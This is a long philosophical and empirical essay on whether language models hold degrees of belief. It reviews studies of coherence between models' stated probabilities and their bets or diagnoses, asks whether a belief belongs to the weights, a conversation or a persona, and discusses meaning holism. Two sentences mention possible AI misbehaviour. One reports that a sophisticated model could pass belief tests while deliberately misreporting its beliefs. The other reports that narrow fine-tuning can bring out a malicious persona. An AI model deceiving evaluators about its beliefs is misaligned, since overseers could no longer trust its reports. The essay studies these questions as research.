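Other researchers have looked for agreement among a model's answers and found much less of it. Their tests usually compare the answers with the rules of probability, and philosophers disagree about whether a model ought to follow those rules. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires any method of measuring a model's beliefs to give coherent results. If a method gave very different results for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", we could not say what the model believed about the two numbers. *Are language models rational?* (2024) suggests instead that a model might be expected to have incoherent beliefs if it faithfully captured the text it learned from, because the people who write that text constantly contradict each other. This argument may show that incoherence isn't a fault in a model, but it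 doesn't help a researcher decide which of two contradictory answers gives the model's belief.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements and recorded its probability that the patient had diabetes, then did the same after adding the remaining measurements. They also obtained the model's estimates of how likely those remaining measurements were for a patient with diabetes and for one without. Given these estimates and the first probability, Bayes' theorem determines what the second probability should be, much as in the example of the shop's car park.

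The average squared gap between the right figure and the model's own was 0.06 for the most consistent model and up to 0.25 for the others, or errors of about 24 and 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the extra information made the second probability a worse guide to the real diagnosis than the first.

In a second experiment, the models bet on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the market gives it 45%. Under every condition, each model chose the side its stated probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side more often than not. In a trial with a fair coin, six of the seven models always picked the right side, so most of them understood the task. Each model's bets were also consistent across two goals, one of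 which rewarded more caution, with a correlation of around 85% to 90% between the directions of the two sets of bets.

If the models had been betting at random, each would have matched its stated probability about half the time, and its two sets of bets would not have agreed. Something systematic must have governed the bets, and it could be a strong lean towards one side. A model that is reluctant to bet on yes will often bet against its stated probability, but it may still bet on yes more readily as its belief gets stronger. In Smolin and Wilder's equation, α would account for the reluctance, and the model would still count as having a single belief. The match rate that Pal and colleagues report counts every bet against the stated probability as a failure, so it cannot on its own distinguish this kind of lean from bets unrelated to the belief.

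Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, designed their tests so that a model's preferences would not matter. Wilder is also an author of this paper, which is the source of Smolin and Wilder's requirement that the curve must rise. The researchers gave four models descriptions of patients with possible heart disease, diabetes, fever or persistent crying. Each model stated the probability of a condition in one conversation and, in a separate one, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

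In their first test, the researchers checked whether the stated probability reflects all the model's information relevant to the decision. Suppose a model gives a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only twenty of them. If those twenty turn out to have the disease more often than the other eighty, the model had information about them that its stated probability didn't reflect. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed this test. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by 5% to 6% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In the second test, the researchers checked whether the model became more likely to diagnose the condition as its stated probability rose. Nine of the sixteen combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed,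 and in the other six the actions might not have changed between some levels of probability.

A model that passes both tests behaves exactly as some roughly rational agent with that belief would. Yamin and colleagues prove that no test can show more than this using only stated probabilities and actions, unless it assumes something about the model's preferences. They compare a pass to a failure to disprove the model's report, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

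Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having a model take in evidence. For each, they measured the "information processing gap", which is how far the model's update deviates from an update by Bayes' theorem. Some ways gave nearly perfect Bayesian updates. In others, the model seemed to use a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the probabilities models supply for the calculation are wrong. For example, if a model overestimates how common high blood glucose is among people with diabetes, an exact calculation will carry the mistake through to the diagnosis, while a cruder rule may avoid it. A model that departs from Bayes' theorem may therefore have a belief that guides it quite well, along with poor estimates of the quantities the theorem needs.

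### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because the tests measure different things. The rules of probability connect a model's belief in one claim with its beliefs in others, while z summarises its answers about a single claim. Suppose a model estimates that 40% of patients like this one exercise, and that the disease affects 10% of those who exercise and 30% of those who don't. It should then put this patient's probability of having the disease at 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22. If it answers 0.35 and consistently diagnoses, bets and screens as though the chance were 0.35, it violates those rules but still has a usable degree of belief that the patient is ill.

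Yamin and colleagues also checked this kind of sum and found that models that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on the sums. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applied the same rule to seven frontier models and found that their coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular items and was a sign that the model was wrong about them. If so, a model may have a belief about one patient that fits with its other beliefs but no such belief about the next, and an average over all the patients would hide the difference.

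How researchers extract a probability also matters. Pal and colleagues took their diabetes probabilities from a single letter, T or F, produced without any reasoning, whereas Smolin and Wilder always asked for reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models without reasoning fail at accurate Bayesian inference even in simple settings. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models held to the answers in which they had more confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank correlation between confidence and holding firm was 0.59 when they measured confidence by sampling a hundred answers, but 0.04 when they used the probability of the next word. Pal and colleagues accept that some of the inconsistency they found may come from poor ways of extracting confidence.

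Some of it may also arise when a model puts a probability into words. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) recovered coherent probabilities from models' internal representations, which suggests that models lose information when they write a probability as text. However, the method imposes the rules of probability during extraction, so the coherence comes partly from the method itself. A similar loss could explain why Yamin and colleagues' models failed the first test. For example, a model that rounds its probabilities to the nearest ten per cent will give the same figure for patients it would treat differently. Smolin and Wilder repeated that test using z, inferred from all sixteen answers, instead of the single stated probability. For highly capable models, the decisions then added little information about the true outcome,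 with an average violation of under 5% relative to how common the outcome was.

The studies conflict on betting. Both groups asked models to state a probability and to bet on the same event, and Pal and colleagues concluded that the bets did not follow from the beliefs. The results most likely differ because Smolin and Wilder's best models are newer and stronger. Their own weak models gave loosely related answers and were reluctant to bet, and in 2025 *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* reported that larger and more capable models, tested before any training as assistants, update more coherently. But no model appears in both studies, and within Pal and colleagues' sample a model's forecasting ability was only moderately related to its betting. Running GPT-4o through the sixteen prompts, or GPT-5.6 Terra through the Metaculus bets, would help test this explanation.

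### Who holds the belief

Two answers can contradict each other only if they belong to the same believer. Smolin and Wilder's prompts all go to one set of weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, but each answer follows its own reasoning. If every conversation has its own believer, the sixteen answers about a patient come from sixteen believers. This has some practical importance because *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that probabilities collected in different conversations frequently broke basic rules, such as the rule that two descriptions of the same event should receive the same probability. Within a single dialogue, the stronger models were mostly coherent. That could mean that a belief belongs to a conversation, or only that a model can read the figures it has already given and choose new ones to fit.

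Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about how likely the claim was, without asking for a number, and sampled five different pieces of reasoning for each case. After each piece, they asked for a probability five times. With 30 cases, this gave 750 probabilities in each domain for each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Typically, about half the variance in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning the model had already produced.

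The figure describes variation within one case. If a model's 25 probabilities for a patient have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, those that follow the same piece of reasoning will have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The figure does not include differences between patients, so it is compatible with the high concordance in the main experiment. A seventy-year-old with diabetes and a healthy student will get very different probabilities whichever line of reasoning the model takes.

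In a larger version, the researchers sampled twenty pieces of reasoning for each case and followed each with all sixteen prompts. They then used the probability reports to predict the decisions, and the decisions to predict the reports. The answers they predicted from followed either the same piece of reasoning as the answers being predicted or a different piece about the same case. Answers that followed different reasoning helped somewhat, but those that followed the same reasoning were generally better predictors, sometimes substantially. Since the patient's profile was the same in both conditions, the improvement must come from the reasoning. This partly answers the objection that the agreement comes only from the profile.

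An instance, which is a model together with the text now in its context window, can therefore have a degree of belief that other instances of the same model lack. It can even change that degree of belief without new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* reports an experiment in which models answered the same question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. A coherent thinker should not expect repeating its own answers to shift its opinion in a particular direction, because if it expected such a shift, it should change its opinion now. But the models' probabilities drifted in the early rounds.

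The philosophical literature offers several candidates for what holds a language model's beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that even someone who regards these beliefs as a useful fiction has to choose among the candidates, because the fiction has to be about something in particular. They report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the most obvious candidate, the weights, because a model in this sense is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its beliefs would fit. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

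Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the better candidate for the believer is a thread, a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation. He credits threads with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. A thread can survive a change of model. Suppose a user mentions that a bridge is closed, and the provider then passes the conversation to a different model that is better at planning routes. For Chalmers, the same quasi-believer learned about the bridge and now plans around it. Beckmann and Butlin instead argue that the believer is the virtual instance, which is one model running through one conversation. On their view, the second model is a new believer that has inherited the first one's record of the conversation.

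Beckmann and Butlin's argument relies on the vectors that a language model stores as it processes each token, which it can consult at every later step. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to earlier positions through these vectors. Beckmann and Butlin use this against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that the steps of a conversation share only a transcript and a set of weights, and that this is too little to sustain a lasting mind. Birch could reply that the stored vectors are computed from the transcript and the weights, so anyone with both could reproduce them. Smolin and Wilder did much the same in their larger experiment, where they replayed each piece of reasoning to the model before every new question. The answers still depended on which piece was replayed. This result is equally consistent with one lasting instance and with a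 series of short-lived instances that read the same text.

The main experiment seems to weaken Chalmers's third objection to the weights. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers about a patient, each following a separate piece of reasoning, were close enough for one number to predict them, so it makes sense to speak of what the model tends to believe about the patient. But the prompts were all serious requests for a judgment, and the differences Chalmers has in mind arise in more varied conditions, especially when a model takes on different characters.

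Beckmann and Butlin take these characters, or personas, seriously as candidates for what holds a model's beliefs. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to stable sets of dispositions, and training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can bring out a malicious persona in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin argue that it is hard to dismiss either the view that the believer is a persona within one conversation or the view that it is a persona the same model takes up in many conversations. Wilder wonders whether a model with several personas is a platform that simulates several agents, or one agent with beliefs of its own apart from theirs. Researchers could make this question more concrete with his and Smolin's method, by giving the sixteen prompts to the same model in two personas and checking whether a degree of belief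 inferred from one persona's answers predicts the other's decisions. A negative result would be hard to interpret, though, because a persona might only be playing a part.

Which answers to pool in an inferential profile depends on whose beliefs it is meant to describe. A researcher studying the weights' beliefs should sample many conversations and treat the effect of any one piece of reasoning as noise. A researcher studying what an instance believes halfway through a task has to sample continuations from that point, because a fresh conversation would leave out about half of what makes the instance's answers distinctive.

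### What the number is about

Smolin and Wilder decided before they began what z would be about. They named chronic kidney disease in every prompt in the kidney domain, and set the scale of z by treating the model's stated probability as a probability of that disease. The experiment tests whether the model has a state that works like a degree of belief, and how strong that belief is in each case, but not which belief it is. Any other belief whose strength varied from patient to patient in the same way would predict the answers equally well. The version with two numbers doesn't help, because all the questions concern the same event and so could not reveal a second belief.

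When the model wants to vote out a player in Werewolf, whom we can call Jamie, the researchers interpret its answers as a belief that Jamie is a werewolf. The answers could also express a belief that Jamie has been behaving suspiciously, if the model treats being a werewolf as just behaving suspiciously. With either belief, the model would give a high probability that Jamie is a werewolf, vote against Jamie and accept the bet. But the two beliefs have different implications. If Jamie is a werewolf, another player who defended Jamie may be one too, whereas Jamie's suspicious behaviour alone is much weaker evidence about that player.

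None of the sixteen prompts tests for such consequences, and all of them mention the claim, so they can't show whether the model relies on it when it isn't mentioned. A fuller inferential profile would cover both, but the model's answers would then depend on more than one belief. For example, whether the model suspects Jamie's defender also depends on whether it thinks werewolves know who their partners are, and on how often it thinks an honest player would defend a friend.

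## Why changing one belief seems to change all the others

Suppose the model that suspects Jamie learns that, in this version of Werewolf, the werewolves do not know who their partners are. It should stop treating "Jamie is a werewolf" as a reason to suspect the player who defended Jamie, but it has no new reason to trust Jamie. We would normally say that its belief about Jamie has not changed. However, "Jamie is a werewolf" now has a different inferential role for the model, and if that role fixes the content, the model has replaced its old belief with a new one. The same reasoning applies to nearly all beliefs, because their consequences depend on other beliefs. It leads to holism, here the view that all the inferences a claim takes part in help to fix its content.

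### The argument for holism

The philosophers Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out this reasoning as an argument from two premises, although they think it fails. With a further premise about auxiliary beliefs, it runs as follows:

1. A belief's inferential role fixes its content.
2. What a thinker infers to and from a claim depends on the thinker's auxiliary beliefs.
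3. No principled line separates the inferences that fix content from the rest.
4. So a change in any belief changes the content of every belief connected with it.

The premise about auxiliary beliefs draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that we never test a claim against experience in isolation. A walker who hears a rattle will infer that the snake is dangerous only if she believes that rattling snakes are venomous, or something similar. Such connections soon link distant subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), for example, gives a chain of inferences from "squirrel" through "animal" and "koala" to "Australia".

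Quine is also the source of the premise that no principled line separates inferences that belong to a word's meaning from inferences that depend on facts about the world. If there were such a line, the inference from "snake" to "animal" would belong to the meaning of "snake", while the inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous" would depend on a fact about snakes. Drawing it requires a class of analytic truths, which are true because of what their words mean and not because of how the world is. *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020) explains Quine's objection with the sentence "No bachelor is married", which becomes the logical truth "No unmarried man is married" when we replace "bachelor" with a synonym. But Quine could find no account of synonymy that did not itself rely on intuitions about which sentences are analytic. Philosophers have since become more hopeful of drawing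 the line, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though their proposals remain controversial.

Fodor and Lepore point out that the argument is a slippery slope, so its conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. We cannot say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but it doesn't follow that one grain is a heap. In the same way, having no principled way to separate the inferences that fix content from those that don't does not prove that every inference helps to fix it.

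The other weak point is an unstated assumption. The premises show at most that changing a belief changes what determines content. To conclude that the content itself changes, we must assume that any change in what determines content also changes the content. Many things do not work this way. For example, votes determine who wins an election, but a few hundred people can change their votes without changing the winner. Philosophers who identify content with inferential role must accept the assumption. Those who say only that inferential role determines content can reject it, but they must then explain which changes in role leave content unchanged.

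### The rattlesnake

Block illustrates the conclusion with two people, only one of whom infers "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake". If every inference counts towards meaning, they mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". When one says "Rattling snakes are dangerous" and the other denies it, they are not disagreeing, because there is no single claim that one accepts and the other rejects. They also cannot change their minds, because a sentence that a person comes to reject no longer means what it meant when they accepted it. Even two people who both accept the sentence may not agree, because they almost certainly differ in some other belief about snakes and would then mean different things by it.

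A single difference of opinion can spread to other beliefs. In a hypothetical example, models A and B agree about how likely a rattling snake is to be dangerous if rattling snakes are venomous, and how likely it is if they are not, but disagree about whether rattling snakes are venomous. They can therefore also disagree about how likely a rattling snake is to be dangerous overall.

| Claim | Model A | Model B |
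|---|---|---|
| Rattling snakes are venomous | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| This rattling snake is dangerous, if rattling snakes are venomous | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| This rattling snake is dangerous, if they are not venomous | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| This rattling snake is dangerous | 0.865 | 0.27 |

The last row follows from the others. Model A's figure is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865, and model B's is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27.

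The difference also affects claims that depend on whether the snake is dangerous. Suppose both models give "Walkers should keep away" a probability of 0.9 if the snake is dangerous and 0.2 if it is not, and both think venom matters to walkers only because it makes a snake dangerous. Model A then gives the claim a probability of about 0.81, and model B gives it about 0.39. The gap between the models shrinks from 0.70 for venom to about 0.60 for danger and 0.42 for the advice to walkers. It would keep shrinking for claims further removed from venom, but it would rarely vanish.

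Field's conditional probabilities include those given unrelated sentences. Given "Today is Tuesday", for example, "This rattling snake is dangerous" still has a probability of 0.865 for model A and 0.27 for model B. The roles therefore differ almost everywhere, except where the added sentence settles whether rattling snakes are venomous. If content is the whole role, the models have different beliefs about danger as well as about venom. A gap of 0.004 would make their contents as different as a gap of 0.6 would, because two roles are either identical or not. Most people would instead say that the two models understand "dangerous" in the same way and differ over one fact about snakes, and the matching figures in the second and third rows support this.

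### What holism would mean for a model

Suppose researchers fine-tune model B by training it further on a small set of passages from books about reptiles. Its probability that rattling snakes are venomous rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and its probability that this snake is dangerous rises from 0.27 to 0.865. If holism is true, training has replaced the model's beliefs about snakes, and probably most of its other beliefs, with new ones. The researchers then cannot report that the model has changed its mind about the snake, because there is no claim that it used to doubt and now accepts. They would also have no common measure for comparing its profiles from before and after training.

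Whether a new line of context has the same effect depends on whether the profile describes the model's weights or a single instance. If a user tells model B that rattling snakes are venomous, its weights do not change, and it was already disposed to make the inferences it would make after reading that sentence. A profile of the weights would therefore stay the same if it covered the model's inferences after every possible text. The profile of an instance would change, because the instance now infers danger from a rattle. Each message would then replace the instance's old beliefs with new ones, including beliefs about matters the message never mentioned.

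Holism makes even ordinary reasoning puzzling. An argument is valid only if its words keep their meanings from the premises to the conclusion. If a model reasons step by step to the new belief that a snake is dangerous, then on a holistic theory that belief changes what the model means by "snake". The word would mean something different in the conclusion than in the premises, so the argument would be invalid.

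Fodor was especially worried about psychology. We expect that a thirsty person who believes there is a glass of water in front of them will usually try to drink it. This generalisation is useful only if many people can share that belief. Similarly, a safety researcher may want to establish that models which believe a user is in danger will advise calling for help. If no two models share a belief, that generalisation can't apply to more than one of them.

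### Brown cows and compositionality

A determined holist could accept all of this and say that people never, strictly speaking, disagree. Fodor and Lepore have another argument, intended to work even against this holist. They argue that meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not, so meanings cannot be inferential roles. A language is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Compositionality would explain how people can understand sentences they have never encountered, and why a language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John.

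In Fodor and Lepore's example, someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but may not infer it from "brown" or from "cow". The inference seems to come from her opinion of brown cows and not from either word, so the inferential role of the phrase includes something that the roles of its parts do not supply.

Replacing inferences with probabilities does not seem to help. Suppose two farmers each know of 1,000 cows, ten of them brown, and of 1,000 brown things, including those ten cows. The first farmer believes that only nine of the brown cows are fierce. The second believes that only nine black cows and nine brown bears are fierce. Both give a 0.9% chance that a cow picked at random is dangerous, and the same chance for a brown thing. But the first gives a brown cow a 90% chance of being dangerous and the second gives it none, so no formula could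 calculate the probability for brown cows from the probabilities for cows and brown things alone.

Block replies that this overlooks the conditional probabilities in Field's roles. Given "This is brown", the first farmer assigns "This cow is dangerous" a probability of 0.9, and the second assigns it 0. Their disagreement about brown cows is therefore already part of the role of a sentence about cows.

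Block makes the same point about words. People infer from one sentence to another, not from one word to another, so a word gets its inferential role from the sentences that contain it. If we count the inference from "This is a rattling snake" to "This is dangerous", we should also count it towards the role of "snake", which then includes the inference to "dangerous if rattling". Combined with "rattling", this gives the inference to "dangerous" that neither word seemed to supply. So inferential roles are compositional if we count every inference. Fodor and Lepore could object that this is far too many inferences to count, but then they are objecting to holism and have no separate argument from compositionality. For Block, the real issue is how many inferences belong to a role.

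Fodor and Lepore object that counting the inference as part of the meaning would make "Rattling snakes are dangerous" analytic, which they find preposterous. Block answers that they have given no argument for calling this preposterous, since the two sides dispute whether danger is part of the meaning of "snake".

Block has the stronger argument here, but his reply gives up one attraction of compositionality. If the role of "snake" already includes the role of every sentence about snakes, that role cannot explain how someone understands a new sentence about them. Block accepts this. He thinks a theory of meaning only has to say that the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of the whole. He leaves it to psychologists to find out how people store and combine those meanings.

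### Similar roles

Many holists say that thinkers who never share exactly the same content can still have similar contents, and that this similarity is enough for disagreement and changes of mind. Models A and B would then be able to disagree about the snake if they meant nearly the same thing by "dangerous". Fodor and Lepore (1999) criticise this proposal in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, where they describe it as popular with philosophers and cognitive scientists.

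It is difficult to explain what makes the two models' contents similar. We cannot say that the models make mostly the same inferences, because under holism they share none. For example, both models give "This rattling snake is dangerous" a probability of 0.95 on the supposition that rattling snakes are venomous. This is the same inference only if "venomous" has the same content for both models, and under holism it does not, because they disagree about which snakes are venomous. The same problem arises for any other inference that the models appear to share.

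Counting the sentences that both models accept is also not enough. The English word "gift" and the German word "Gift" have the same letters, but the German word means poison. Matching words are evidence of matching beliefs only if we already know that the words mean the same. A researcher who compares the figures for "This rattling snake is dangerous" before and after training, 0.27 and 0.865, assumes that the sentence makes the same claim both times.

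Thinkers may also differ too much for similarity to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that a person who has never been to Omaha may share very few beliefs about it with a person who grew up there. Fodor and Lepore add that if sameness of meaning comes in degrees, compositionality must too. They doubt that it makes sense to say that "John loves Mary" sort of expresses the proposition that John loves Mary.

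This defeats any account that defines similarity as having many beliefs in common. It does not show that every account of similarity must fail, and Fodor and Lepore concede that nobody has shown that. A successful account would have to compare two inferential roles without first assuming that some of the claims in them have the same content.

### Revising beliefs together

Holism about content is easy to confuse with holism about evidence, the view that evidence counts for or against beliefs as a group. Suppose a rattling snake bites a zookeeper and she comes to no harm. This conflicts with her beliefs taken together, so she has to decide which to drop. She could give up her belief that rattling snakes are venomous, or she could decide that this snake injected no venom or that the rattling came from something else in the enclosure.

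None of this requires "venomous" to change its meaning, and the keeper's choice makes sense only if each claim keeps its content while she considers whether to give it up. To get from holism about evidence to holism about content, we need another premise, such as verificationism, the view that a sentence's meaning is the way we would verify it. If that view is right and we can verify sentences only in groups, then each sentence's meaning depends on the rest of its group. But someone can accept that beliefs face evidence together and reject verificationism, as Fodor did. Jacob reports that Fodor thought holism about evidence essential to how people form beliefs, but rejected holism about content.

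This distinction affects how we should interpret experiments on models. Suppose researchers train a model to accept that rattling snakes are venomous, and its answers about hiking boots and first aid change as well. They would have to measure how far such changes spread, but even a wide spread would show only that the model revises its beliefs together, as a reasonable thinker should. To conclude that the model's concept of a snake had also changed, we would have to assume that every inference about snakes helps determine that concept.

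### Fodor's atomism

Fodor thought the way to avoid holism was to deny that inferential role fixes content at all. Replacing inferential role with the patterns in which words occur in text, as some theories of meaning inspired by language models do, would not avoid holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these theories among the sources of holism because they too define each word's meaning by its relations to other words.

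Fodor's alternative is atomism, the view that a state can have its content without any inferential relation to other states. On his version, a person's concept of a horse is about horses because horses have a lawlike connection to occurrences of that concept in the person's mind. Someone could therefore have the concept of an elm without having the concept of a tree. *Reference and Naturalism* (Bilgrami 1998) describes atomism as allowing even for a thinker with only one belief. Atomism also explains how two people can hold very different opinions about snakes and still be thinking about the same thing, because snakes can cause "snake" thoughts in both of them.

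If concepts get their meaning from what causes them, mistakes become hard to explain. A distant donkey can also make someone think "horse", so the concept may seem to be about both horses and distant donkeys. Fodor replies that donkeys would not cause "horse" thoughts if horses did not, whereas horses would cause them even if donkeys did not. Jacob suspects that this reply already relies on the distinction between correct and mistaken uses that it is meant to explain. It is also unclear what would have to cause thoughts involving "unless" or "quickly".

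A further problem arises when someone thinks about one thing in two ways. Bilgrami discusses Kripke's example of Pierre, who grows up in Paris believing that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there, and says that London is not pretty, without realising that it is the city he calls "Londres". If content depends only on what a word refers to, Pierre contradicts himself, even though he is reasoning well. Fodor answers that the two beliefs involve different mental words with the same content, just as "London" and "Londres" are different words for one city.

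Bilgrami objects that the same puzzle can arise with a single name. Someone may hear about the pianist Paderewski and the statesman Paderewski and not realise they are one man. Fodor could say that this person has two mental words, but our only reason for thinking so is the way the person reasons, so Fodor would be relying on inferential role after all. Jacob adds that Fodor's answer threatens the psychological explanations he wanted to protect. Suppose a man drinks from a mug because he believes it contains water, but does not believe it contains H₂O because he lacks that concept. The difference between the two beliefs matters to what he does. But on Fodor's account they have the same content, so content cannot explain that difference.

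Atomism would also break the link between a language model's inferential profile and the content of its beliefs. A profile of Pierre would show two sets of inferences, one for "London" and one for "Londres", but an atomist would say that both names have the same content. To find out what a model means by "snake", an atomist would instead have to ask what causes the model to use the word. If the model was trained only on text, the cause is people's writing about snakes, and it is unclear whether so indirect a connection with the animals would be enough to give the word its content.

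## Ways to limit holism

Philosophers who reject Fodor's atomism and hold that inference helps determine content need another way to stop a change in one belief from changing the content of all the others. They could let fewer inferences determine content, hold the thinker's background beliefs fixed, require only similar inferential roles instead of identical ones, or compare sentences only within a single thinker. Researchers could try a version of each on a language model.

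### Counting only some inferences

Molecularism is the view that only a privileged set of inferences fixes a claim's content. If the set includes the inference from "snake" to "animal" but not the one from "rattling snake" to "dangerous", models A and B could mean the same thing by "snake" even though they disagree about whether rattling snakes are venomous. Only a small part of each model's profile would bear on content, and the rest would show what the model thinks about snakes.

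Traditionally, the privileged inferences are the analytic ones, which are good because of what words mean. Quine's doubts about synonymy were only part of his case against them. Salis (2015) explains in *Counterfactually robust inferences, modally ruled out inferences, and semantic holism* that a truth that depends on meaning alone should be one that no experience could lead us to revise. But what people take the world to be like always affects which inferences they accept. Brandom (2007) presents the objection in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges* as a demand for evidence. We attribute meanings to people to explain how they use words, so if only some inferences fix meaning, the difference should show up in use. Quine considered several ways it might show up, such as a refusal to revise, and rejected them all.

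A researcher could ask a model which inferences hold by definition. However, the model was trained on dictionaries and philosophy papers, so its answer may reflect only what English speakers usually call a definition. She could instead try to argue the model out of each inference and give more weight to those it keeps. But a model may give up "A widower is not a bachelor" sooner than "The Earth goes round the Sun", even though the second is a fact of astronomy rather than a definition.

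Block raises a problem that would remain even if Quine were wrong: there are too few traditional analytic truths to distinguish one word from another. Cats are animals, living beings and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals, living beings and grown-up puppies. If we replace the nouns for cats, dogs and their young with arbitrary labels, nothing distinguishes the two lists. Adding that cats are feline and dogs are canine doesn't help, because we would then need something to distinguish "feline" from "canine". Block thinks it would also be hard to justify adding a dog's looks but not its bark, and "Dogs bark" is not analytic. A profile containing only analytic inferences therefore couldn't distinguish a model's beliefs about cats from its beliefs about dogs.

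A larger set of inferences, including some about barking or litter trays, would distinguish "cat" from "dog". Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, a defence of holism, quotes Lenat and Feigenbaum on very large databases of facts. If someone renamed every term in the database G001, G002 and so on, a reader could use knowledge of the world to work out what each name must stand for, and this gets easier as the database grows. Counting fewer inferences therefore makes it easier for two models to share a belief but harder to tell which belief they share.

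### Inferences that survive a change of circumstances

Sellars proposed a different privileged set: the counterfactually robust inferences, which would still be good if circumstances were different. In Brandom's example, the coin in his pocket would melt at 1083.4°C if it were copper, so the inference from "copper" to that melting point helps fix what "copper" means. The inference from "in my pocket" to "copper" does not count, even if every coin in his pocket happens to be copper, because a nickel would not become copper if he put it there. Brandom thinks this meets Quine's demand, because people treat lawful connections differently from coincidences. The privileged inferences are also open to revision, since we need experiments to find the temperature at which copper melts.

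To test this on a model, a researcher could vary the suppositions in a prompt. She might ask model A to suppose that a certain snake had hatched in a zoo, had been found on another continent, or had lived a century ago, and ask each time whether it would be dangerous if it rattled. The prompts need the form "if the snake had hatched in a zoo", not "if the snake hatched in a zoo". For comparison, she could use an accidental regularity, such as that all the snakes on the top shelf of a reptile house are venomous. The model may infer "venomous" from "on the top shelf" for the snakes that are there, but it should not conclude that a harmless grass snake would be venomous if a keeper moved it to that shelf. She would score each inference by the share of suppositions under which the model still draws it, and only inferences with high scores would count towards content.

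Every inference fails under some supposition. For example, a rattling snake would be much less dangerous if a vet had removed its fangs, and copper melts at a higher temperature under high pressure. The researcher has to decide which suppositions to leave out, which requires already knowing how fangs are connected with danger. She also cannot just keep the inferences that follow from laws of nature. Salis points out that the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is robust although no law of nature supports it, and he quotes Brandom's observation that even contingent claims support some counterfactual inferences.

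The test also fails to remove the inference on which models A and B disagree. Their disagreement is about biology, and neither model's answer will change when the researcher changes the snake's birthplace. Model A will infer that a snake from a zoo would be dangerous if it rattled, and model B will infer that it probably would not be. If the inferences that each model treats as robust fix its contents, the two models still mean different things by "rattling snake".

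Salis draws a distinction that avoids this result. On his reading of Sellars, content depends on which inferences really are robust, not on which ones a thinker takes to be robust. The facts about snakes then help to fix what "rattling snake" means for both models, and at least one of them has a mistaken conception of such snakes, so they can disagree. But a profile shows only what a model takes to follow from a claim, so on this view it is evidence of the claim's content and does not fix it. Brandom further concludes that people who are wrong about the laws of nature have incorrect concepts as well as incorrect beliefs, and that every newly discovered law changes our concepts. Salis finds this inconsistent with the idea that actual laws fix concepts, because the laws were the same before we discovered them. A discovery would change only our grasp of the concepts.

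Salis admits there is no direct argument that robust inferences fix content. He defends the weaker claim that non-robust inferences do not. His examples include the inference from a T-shirt's being in his wardrobe to its being red, and from a tree's being in his garden to its being an elm. He challenges critics to find an inference of this kind that does help to fix a concept. His claim is plausible and gives researchers a reason to ignore coincidences when they use a profile to work out content. Salis thinks that excluding these inferences is enough to avoid the damaging kind of holism, but hardly anyone would have thought they fixed content, and all the lawful connections, such as those between snakes, venom and danger, remain.

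Salis also separates what fixes a concept from what someone must know to use it. A child can have the concept of copper after learning only a few of the many inferences an expert knows. If Salis is right, a model could believe that a coin is copper without knowing copper's melting point. But the few inferences the model does make may not be enough to show that its belief is about copper rather than bronze.

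### Stating the background beliefs

Models A and B differ over the snake only because they have different beliefs about venom. Both answer 0.95 when a prompt states that rattling snakes are venomous, and both answer 0.10 when it states that they are not. A profile built from such prompts records what a model infers from a claim together with a stated background. Frege's test for sameness of content already had this form.

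The method also works for comparing one model at two times. If model B's answers with the background stated are still 0.95 and 0.10 after training on the reptile books, the researcher has good reason to say that the model's belief about venom changed but that it still means the same by "dangerous". She should also check that the model is using the stated background, because a model that firmly believes rattling snakes are venomous may keep relying on that belief even when told otherwise. For example, she could ask whether someone bitten by the snake would need antivenom.

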